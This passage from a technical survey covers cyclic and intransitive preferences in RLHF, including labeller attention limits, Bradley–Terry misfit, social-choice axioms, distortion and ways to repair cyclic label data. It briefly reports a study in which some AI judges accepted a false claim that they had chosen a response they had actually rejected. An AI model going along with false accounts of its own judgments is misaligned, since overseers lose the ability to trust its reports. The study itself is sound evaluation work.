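L(A,B) is the log-odds of choosing A, and R is the score a labeller would give after checking everything relevant. The multiplier b is how much attention the difference receives, and d is a default tendency, such as choosing the first or the longer answer. Suppose A is 3 points better than C because C contains a subtle factual error. With full attention (b = 1) and no default tendency (d = 0), labellers would choose A 95% of the time. With b = 0.1, they would choose it 57% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit to that pair alone would give the two responses nearly equal scores.

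Limited attention alone can make cycle sums nonzero, but it cannot create a cycle among majorities, and neither can the multipliers for related models. Limited attention does leave more pairs near 50%, which produces more cycles in single labels.

A majority cycle becomes possible when labellers also fall back on a default. For example, labellers might compare three answers about a medicine. Answer A is correct but doesn't mention the dose, B is badly organised but gives the right dose, and C is long and polished but gives the wrong one. Labellers prefer A to B because it is clearer. When they compare B with C, they notice that the doses conflict, look up the right one and choose B. Nothing in A draws attention to the error in C, so they choose C over A because it is fuller. The majority preferences form a cycle even though C is the worst answer.

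Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate quality, attention and defaults, because a suitable choice of defaults makes any set of scores fit the same votes. More labels of the same kind help only with noise. In the example with b = 0.1, a developer who knows b and the 3-point gap still needs at least 37 independent labels to tell which response is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If labellers ignore the difference completely, no number of labels is enough.

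The developer can check more directly by giving a second group of labellers more time, a reference answer or a list of claims to verify. If the vote on A against C moves from 57% towards 95%, the difference was hard to see under the original conditions. If the vote stays near 57%, the responses are probably close in quality, or the help didn't direct labellers to the relevant difference.

Response times offer cheaper evidence, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that they cost almost nothing to collect. In a common psychological model, a labeller's leaning drifts towards one response at a speed equal to the score gap, with random movement on top, until it reaches a threshold. With the thresholds in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the gap equals

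[p(A,B) − p(B,A)] / (2 × average response time).

The paper uses this relationship to help a reward model adapt to kinds of labellers absent from its training data. The paper also proves that such adaptation is impossible in general from binary labels alone.

Xing tested the link between response time and difficulty on data from a visual task in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap in closeness was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, and its response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still so little that a developer would need many response times to learn much. Sensitivity to the same gap also varied between people by a factor of six.

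The visual task had no hidden information, but a labeller comparing responses can fail to notice a factual error. That labeller will either hesitate, as with a near-tie, or choose quickly on style. Response times therefore measure how large the difference seemed to the labeller, so they may not reveal the errors that the attention account is about.

### Answers without a settled preference

Some labellers may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever features stand out. A labeller without a preference chooses more or less at random and produces cycles at the chance rate. A constructed preference can change predictably with the wording, so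 averaging over more labellers may not remove the wording's effect.

The best evidence comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They made these classifications by judging the content, and they selected only cases with inconsistent scores, so the percentages do not show how common either problem is.

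Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The same researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five annotators drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half.

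This result shows that the verdict depends on who is on the panel, but it is weaker evidence that the excluded annotators lacked preferences. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from serious cases can also receive a high inconsistency score. Restricting the panels to the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and restricting them to the less consistent half changed it on 11. The simulation did not include a randomly chosen half, which would have shown how many verdicts change merely because the pool of annotators differs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether such filtering improves a reward model.

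People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

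This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page no longer showed the other response and people may have trusted the website over their memory. Some explanations matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though the person did not report a swap. A stronger test would be to present the same pair again later and check whether the choice changed.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges by telling them they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The judges were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. Some relied on their own written reasoning to detect the error. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 52% when the record contained its choice without its reasons.

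The simplest check on human annotators is to show them some items twice without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeats cannot detect annotators who are each consistent but interpret the instructions differently from one another. If one person reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as comforting, both may pass, and their pooled votes can still form a cycle.

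### Whether a cycle is a mistake

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay one coin for each improvement. They start with A, pay a coin to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to get A back. They now have what they started with and three fewer coins, and a trader could repeat this until they ran out of money.

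The argument assumes that the person accepts each trade without looking ahead. Someone who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first exchange and keep both the coins and the cyclic preferences. But Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues in which language models with intransitive preferences were directly vulnerable to this kind of exploitation, so the argument matters in practice for an AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates.

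The money-pump argument has less force against a cycle in pooled votes, because a majority is not an agent. Suppose three people hold the rankings in the Condorcet example (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) and vote on each exchange, with every member paying one coin when it passes. Each exchange passes by two votes to one if its supporters value the change at more than a coin. After three exchanges, they have each lost three coins and are back with A, which every one of them would have rejected. Each person's ranking is transitive, so the loss comes from deciding by a series of majority votes. The developer also has no wrong label to correct, since changing any of the three majorities would misreport what the labellers prefer.

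A cycle proves a mistake when the question has a correct order. If a model judges Denver larger than Detroit, Detroit larger than Boston, and Boston larger than Denver, at least one answer is false. The same applies when labellers compare responses by the number of factual errors. A cycle in judgments of overall quality doesn't prove a mistake if people may reasonably weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently.

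Researchers who study AI judges often treat transitivity as a sign of competence. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It describes transitivity as generally desirable in a judge, but notes that a fully general model of preferences must be able to represent intransitive ones.

Andrews notes that it is unclear whether even a single AI model's judgments should agree when it plays different roles, such as a cautious pension adviser and a venture investor. A cycle that appears only when the tester combines answers from different roles is another case of pooling.

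Coherent preferences can also be bad, as with the model that spends every budget on tomatoes and the judge that always picks the longer answer. Andrews cites research in which larger language models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Penalising cycles without checking what replaces them could therefore make the preferences worse.

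## What a reward model learns from data that violate the conditions

Bradley–Terry training still produces one score per response when preferences form cycles or otherwise violate the model's assumptions, and the scores alone do not reveal the violation. How misleading the scores are depends on both which pairs the labellers compared and which responses they preferred.

### The closest Bradley–Terry probabilities

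Pukdee and colleagues split the average training loss into two parts. Write q(A,B) for the probability that the scores predict, and w(A,B) for the pair's share of all comparisons. Then

average loss = label noise + sum over compared pairs of w(A,B) × KL(A,B),

where

KL(A,B) = p(A,B) log[p(A,B)/q(A,B)] + p(B,A) log[p(B,A)/q(B,A)].

The label noise is the loss that would remain if every prediction were correct, so the choice of scores does not affect it. KL(A,B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one pair. It is zero when the prediction is correct and grows as the prediction gets worse. If labellers choose A over B 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.022 for a prediction of 60% and 0.082 for a prediction of 50%. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often labellers compared it.

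The second part of the loss can reach zero only if Bradley–Terry holds exactly for every compared pair. Pukdee and colleagues also show that when winning and losing responses come independently from two sources, a response's score is the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, a response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores log 3, or about 1.10. Conversely, any probabilities that satisfy Bradley–Terry can arise from some pair of independent sources.

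When no scores fit the data exactly, the scores that minimize the loss still make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, because the derivative of the loss is zero there. These scores are finite, and unique up to an added constant, if the comparisons connect all the responses and no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. If one group does win every time, the gap between its scores and the others' grows for as long as training continues, unless the developer adds a penalty on large scores.

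### A cycle with and without one of its pairs

Suppose labellers choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The misfit adds 0.12 bits of loss per comparison, about 35 times the amount Xing measured in Arena votes.

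Suppose the same labellers never compare A with C. The two remaining pairs form a chain, and some set of scores always fits a chain exactly. Here, A scores 0.85 above B, and B scores 0.85 above C. The reward model then predicts that labellers would choose A over C 84% of the time, although they would do so only 30% of the time.

| Pair never compared | Learned ranking | Prediction for that pair | Actual preference |
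|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C, 84% | 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 84% | 30% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 84% | 30% |

Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is missing. Testing the reward model on new labels for the two compared pairs would not reveal the error, because it predicts those pairs correctly.

A ranking also appears when the pair A and C is undersampled rather than missing. If labellers compare A with C half as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.20 above B and B scores 0.20 above C. If they compare them one tenth as often, both gaps grow to 0.63. A developer could mistake such a ranking for a weak but real preference, when it comes entirely from uneven sampling.

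### A wrong ranking without a cycle

Training can also put the wrong response first even when the majorities are consistent, as in the example from Xing above. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, so the majorities rank the responses A, B, C. Xing assumes that this order is correct, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that labellers notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the difference between A and either of them.

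When log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry scores are close to the least-squares scores, which we can calculate by hand. In the example, the log-odds are about 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Write e for 0.4, so that the last is 5e, and set the score of C to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, the scores a and b minimise

[e − (a − b)]² + [e − a]² + [5e − b]².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, or 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives smaller scores in the same order, 0.99 for A and 1.10 for B.

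| Pair | Labellers' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fit ranks B first because B wins an average of 64% of its comparisons (40% against A and 88% against C), while A wins 60%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that balanced Bradley–Terry training always ranks responses by Borda count, and the same reasoning explains why. If B scores above A, the model predicts that B wins more than half its comparisons with A and wins more often than A against every other response, so B's predicted average win rate is higher. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so B's actual average is higher too.

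The ranking can change if labellers compare some pairs more often than others. In the example, A comes first if labellers compare A with B more than 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs.

The mix of responses matters for the same reason. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that DPO also ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses the developer sampled. In Xing's example, if the developer draws both members of each pair independently from one pool, B ranks first when C makes up more than about 26% of the pool, and A ranks first when C makes up less. Adding poor responses to a dataset can therefore change which good response scores highest, even if nobody's preferences change.

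### Strong preferences and unseen pairs

Predictions for pairs that labellers never compared can be unreliable even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how such predictions respond to small changes in the probabilities for other pairs.

Suppose labellers choose response A over response C 99% of the time and response B over C 98% of the time, but never compare A with B. Bradley–Terry then predicts that they would choose A over B 67% of the time. This prediction changes sharply if the learned probability for A over C is slightly off.

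| Learned p(A,C) | Learned p(B,C) | Predicted p(A,B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

The paper gives 0.96 for the last prediction, but its formula yields 0.995. For a small change in p(A,C), the change in the prediction is larger by a factor of

[p(A,B) × p(B,A)] / [p(A,C) × p(C,A)].

In the middle row, this factor is 22, because nearly equal probabilities close to 100% can correspond to very different score gaps. A probability of 0.9801 means a gap of 3.9, while 0.9999 means a gap of 9.2. In 100 comparisons with C, A would lose about twice at the first probability and almost certainly never at the second, so a couple of careless labels could determine how the reward model ranks A against B.

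Xu and Kankanhalli tested the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for one pair at 99%, varied a second from 0% to 100%, and left the third out of the data. When they asked the trained model about the third pair 200 times, a small change in the training data sometimes swung its answers from almost always choosing one animal to almost always choosing the other, which confirms that the instability occurs. But some of the large swings occurred where the formula does not predict them, so the experiment does not confirm that the formula fully explains the instability. The researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation caused those swings.

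Comparing each of two good responses with a very bad one does little to establish which is better, so a developer who wants to know should have labellers compare the two good ones directly.

### When a unanimous preference is reversed

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. From this perspective, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that estimating one set of scores makes sense when labellers are making noisy judgments of a shared truth, but not when they have different values. They ask whether reward models satisfy two basic conditions:

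- **Pareto optimality.** If every labeller prefers one response to another, it must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the majorities form a ranking, the scores must reproduce it.

Xing's example violates the second condition. If labellers have transitive rankings and compare every pair equally often, and each response's score can be set independently, the scores satisfy the first condition, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate. Ge and colleagues prove that both conditions can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response.

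Suppose each response has two features, and 60% of labellers prefer the response with the higher sum of the two features. The other 40% prefer the response with less of the first feature and ignore the second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The best-fitting reward is 0.27 times the first feature and gives the second no weight. Suppose a near-copy of C has very slightly less of the first feature and a larger increase in the second. Everyone prefers this copy to C, the first group because its total is higher and the second group because it has less of the first feature. But the reward model scores it lower, because only the first feature counts. In the full proof, the dataset also includes near-copies of A and B, so that adding the copies hardly changes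 the best fit.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. For polynomials of degree two, their counterexample uses eight responses. They explain that disagreement between labellers discourages large score gaps, which leaves a limited amount of score difference to distribute across comparisons, and minimizing the loss favours the comparisons that affect it most.

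These results show only that such misrankings can occur, and the misranked responses in the constructions are near-copies whose scores hardly differ. A unanimous preference is also unlikely when there are many labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still receive a higher reward.

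The choice of comparisons can prevent this failure. With a linear reward and suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and have the same length. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

### Strong minorities and weak majorities

Another criticism is that comparisons don't record how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which benefits most users a little but harms low-income students a lot.

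In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss. They assume each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with log-odds equal to s times the difference in utility. The higher s is, the more reliably users choose what they prefer. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

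Suppose s = 5. About 20% of users give A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, A wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs are also tied, so equal scores fit the pooled data exactly, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each alternative's is 0.08.

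This dataset would pass every test of Bradley–Terry. With only one comparison per user, no training method could identify A, because the data would look the same if any other response were the minority's favourite. Gölz and colleagues prove that every such method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.5 for s = 5. Some noise in people's choices is therefore useful, because it carries information about how much they care. If users always chose the response they preferred, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

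RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. If the trained model can move any distance from the reference model, the distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or 6.4 for s = 5. If the trained model must stay close to the reference model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. The following example, adapted from the paper's proof with s = 5, shows why.

| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
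|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Users prefer A to B 71% of the time. But if they compare A and B with C at least 150 times as often as with each other, the comparisons with C dominate the fit, and the reward model scores B higher than A. This would not matter if the trained model could write C, but it does matter if the reference model almost never writes C and the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps C rare. The trained model then has to choose between A and B, and it favours B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's.

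The example requires the responses in the dataset to differ greatly from those the reference model generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the dataset's responses match the model's. They show that the distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise the same concern about Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

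Measured losses can be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Training against pairwise preferences instead of scores, and serving everyone the same mix of coffees, gave a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. Taking group membership into account reduced it to 1.08. The experiment provides little evidence about RLHF on long answers, but it gives a sense of how large measured losses are, which the proofs cannot do.

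### Whether one label per pair solves the problem

Even though reward models can violate such basic conditions, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RLHF works as well as it does because developers collect only one label for most pairs. The paper proves that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and those labels form a ranking, the reward model reproduces it. With one label per pair, a response that wins all its comparisons also receives the highest score.

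With one label per pair, a response either wins or loses each comparison. The proof relies on the fact that its average win rate then depends only on how many other responses it beats, and no longer on the size of each majority. Social choice theorists call ranking by number of wins the Copeland rule.

However, the result concerns agreement with the collected labels, which may differ from the labeller population's majority preferences. In Xing's example, a single label for each pair would match all three majorities only 32% of the time. A would win both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B would win both of its comparisons 35% of the time. In most other cases, the labels would form a cycle and the three scores would be equal.

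A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If the same three kinds of response appear under thousands of prompts, with one label per pair for each prompt, a model that can distinguish the kinds will learn from the combined labels. Those labels favour A over B 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the model again scores B above A. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the scores for each prompt can vary freely, but a reward model does not generalise to new responses that way.

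Xiao and colleagues call the protection "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of hiring more labellers. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with a single majority label before training. In Xing's example, this would put A first, but it would also discard the only information about how strong the preferences were. If the majority labels formed a ranking, no finite scores would fit them best.

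### Whether only the order of the scores matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend reward models on different grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. Any increasing transformation of the true reward is therefore enough, and the Bradley–Terry formula is one of several ways to obtain one. They propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs.

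This is a good answer to some violations. In the earlier example with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60%, the fitted gaps are wrong but the order is right, so a developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one makes the same choice as with correct gaps.

The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning because the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Suppose the reference model writes B 99 times as often as A. After training, the model writes A more often than B only if A's score is higher by more than 4.6β, where β is again the penalty coefficient. Two reward models that rank responses the same way can therefore produce language models that behave differently.

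The argument also doesn't help when the fitted order is wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a true utility and that differences between annotators are random deviations from it. In Xing's example, the fit reverses the order even though a true one exists. Changing the training method may not help either. A classifier that predicts whether a response will win its comparison estimates the average win rate, so with balanced comparisons it would also rank B higher. When labellers disagree about values, there may be no true order to recover.

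*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of such a disagreement. Two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model scores red highest, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is last for two people. The objection is that the developer ends up ranking options by how many comparisons they win without having decided to use that voting rule.

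The rule also rewards dishonest answers. If the three people who prefer blue pretended to like red least, blue would still win 6 comparisons, but green would win 5 and red only 4. Labellers who know how the developer will use their answers could change the result this way.

### What the trained model writes

Optimising the language model usually magnifies errors in the scores. The table shows the case where the reference model writes every option equally often and β = 0.1.

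| Preferences | Highest score | What the trained model writes | What people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% cycle, all pairs compared | Three-way tie | One third each, as before training | No response beats both others |
| 70% cycle, A and C never compared | A | A, over 99.9% | 70% prefer C to A |
| Xing's example | B | B 76%, A 24% | 60% prefer A to B |
| Colours | Red | Red 95%, blue 5% | 60% prefer blue to red |

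In the first row, the comparisons have no effect on the trained model. In the second, chance variation in sampling determines almost everything the model writes. In Xing's example, B scores only 0.12 above A, but the trained model writes B about three times as often as A. At β = 0.01, it would write B more than 99.99% of the time.

DPO gives the same results if the language model can represent any distribution over responses, but real models cannot. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this adds another source of error. In the paper's example, the preferences satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly, with true scores of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. The model has one adjustable parameter, which can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes A more likely, because A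 beats C. This makes B, the best response, less likely, and the average true score falls below its level before training. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the least-squares version of the calculation moves the parameter the other way, towards B. A language model has far more parameters, but also far more possible responses, so it has the same kind of constraint.

Training also changes which comparisons matter. In Xing's example, the trained model almost never writes C, so only the ranking of A and B matters. The reward model gets this ranking wrong because of comparisons with C. If the developer collected new comparisons from the trained model and fitted the scores to those alone, C would make up far less than 26% of the responses, and A would score highest.

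## Removing or preventing violations in the data

A developer who finds violations can collect labels differently, correct or down-weight suspect labels, or delete comparisons until no cycle is left. Deletion always leaves consistent data, so the resulting consistency is not evidence that the labels have become more accurate. A better test is whether a model trained on the changed data agrees more often with people or with known correct answers.

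### Collecting labels with fewer violations

Asking for a ranking is the surest way to avoid cycles in one labeller's choices. *EditScore* (2025), a project on reward models for image editing, had pairs of experts discuss several edited images and rank them in tiers. It then split the rankings into 3,072 pairs, leaving out pairs of images from the same tier. Compared with independent labelling, discussion raised the rate of full agreement on one criterion by 12.12%. Some of that increase could come from experts deferring to a colleague, so it is weak evidence that discussion reduced errors.

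*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains language models directly on tiers. If A is in the top tier, B and C share the second, and D is last, the method contrasts A with the other three, and B and C with D, but never B with C. This avoids training on an arbitrary order between equals. The method cannot repair pairwise votes that contain a cycle, because it needs consistent tiers as input.

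Judging several items together can also be faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with a group interface than with a pairwise one. The group interface also produced the better model in seven of the ten sessions, but if each interface were equally likely to do so, a result at least that good would occur 17% of the time.

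Rating each response separately also rules out cycles, but people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Rankings derived from their pairwise choices agreed better with the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than rankings derived from their ratings (0.71 to 0.87). A developer who switches to ratings to avoid cycles may therefore get less agreement. Asking annotators for ratings or rankings also hides any cycle that separate pairwise choices would have shown.

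Collecting several labels per pair reduces the cycles that arise by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 pairs of responses in two sessions and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". People who picked the better response 80% of the time in each session would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If every pair had this 20% error rate, single labels would form cycles in 16% of triples. Taking the majority of three independent labels per pair would lower this to 9%, and the majority of five to 5%.

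If a true order exists and repeated answers are independent, the number of repeats can stay small even for large sets, because it needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items (*Sorting from Noisy Information*, 2009). Repeats do not help when labellers disagree about values or all overlook the same error.

Clearer criteria help when labellers apply different standards to different pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check labels under three sets of conditions and trained a reward model on each resulting set of labels.

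| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants for checking | 74.2 |

The researchers did not count cycles, so these gains show only that the labels became more useful for training. They warn that fixed guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences. A labeller who must put accuracy before tone will answer consistently, even if they would have chosen differently without that rule.

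Checking facts also takes longer, but apparently no published study has measured how extra time affects cycles. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets often include timestamps but lack information about time on task, breaks and workload, so developers usually cannot study the question afterwards. Asking for reasons adds little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 455 seconds to compare two responses and mark the relevant passages, against 419 seconds for the comparison alone. These marks could help a developer see whether a labeller used a different criterion for each pair in a cycle.

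### Correcting or down-weighting suspect labels

The Skywork researchers also corrected existing labels. They gathered 40 million public comparisons, of which people fully verified fewer than 500,000. They trained one reward model on the human-verified labels and another on labels from AI judges that had seen similar human-labelled examples. In the large-scale consistency check, a label passed if the first model agreed with it and either the second model or the AI judges did too.

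The final training set contained 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the researchers also trained on reversed labels from the 14 million discarded pairs, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. In a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

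Human verification accounted for most of the improvement in an earlier experiment. After eight rounds, the average scores were:

| Training labels | With human guidance | AI filtering only |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered, plus reversed labels | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The unfiltered data gave 72.2, so making labels agree with a reward model helped little unless people had first supplied better labels for that model.

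Liu, Zeng and colleagues say their pipeline resolves intransitive preferences, but they do not report cycle counts. Labels that pass their consistency check all agree with one model's scores, so the labels for a single prompt cannot form a cycle, even if people's majority preferences were cyclic.

A developer who is unsure about a label can give it less weight in the training loss instead of removing it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, kept pairs on which three AI votes were unanimous and discarded those that split 2–1. Four people judged 50 pairs of each kind. Where they reached a consensus, it agreed with the AI label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split pairs.

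Split labels were right 57.9% of the time, slightly better than a coin flip, while unanimous labels were right 77.4% of the time. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the log-odds that it is right, which is 0.32 for a split label and 1.23 for a unanimous one. By that rule, a split label should count about a quarter as much as a unanimous one, although estimates from so few pairs are rough.

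Down-weighting is risky when majority preferences really form a cycle. Halving a pair's weight has the same effect on a Bradley–Terry fit as collecting half as many labels for it. In the earlier cycle with 70% majorities, uneven sampling alone decided which response ranked first.

### Finding the cheapest deletion

The comparisons can be represented as a graph in which an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, with a weight equal to the winning margin. The comparisons to delete are those in the minimum feedback arc set, the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle.

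Suppose each pair receives ten votes, and A beats B 8–2, B beats C 7–3, and C beats A 6–4. Removing any one of these three results breaks the cycle.

| Result removed | Cost | Order that remains |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 2 | A, B, C |
| B over C | 4 | C, A, B |
| A over B | 6 | B, C, A |

The smallest repair removes C's win over A, but it makes the reward model's prediction for that pair worse. Labellers chose A over C 40% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 30 votes predicts 60%, while one fitted only to the other two pairs predicts 90%. Reversing the result, so that A beats C 6–4, would also break the cycle, but the dataset would then misreport which response most labellers preferred.

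Ten votes per pair are too few to establish this cycle. The likelihood-ratio test of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) gives a statistic of 0.40, far below the critical value of 2.71. Collecting more votes would be better than deleting the votes on A and C.

### Why the general problem is hard

In larger sets, cycles overlap, so one deletion can break several of them. Deleting the weakest result in each triangle may therefore remove more data than necessary. *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback ArcSet with Few Passes* (2021) describes the problem as finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest results, known as the Kemeny–Young ranking. The developer then deletes every result that contradicts this ranking.

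The number of possible rankings grows from 120 for five responses to 3.6 million for ten and 2.4 quintillion for twenty. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-hard even when the data contain a result for every pair, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Approximation schemes can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum, but their running time rises steeply as that percentage shrinks. The paper also provides fast exact methods for a special class of comparison graphs.

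This difficulty seldom matters for responses to one prompt. The InstructGPT labellers ranked at most nine responses at a time, and a computer can easily try all 362,880 orders of nine. It matters more for leaderboards and other large sets.

The usual shortcut is a heuristic that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds a ranking from both ends:

1. Put any response that loses to none of the others at the front.
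2. Put any response that beats none of the others at the back.
3. If neither kind exists, put the response with the largest total of wins minus losses next at the front.
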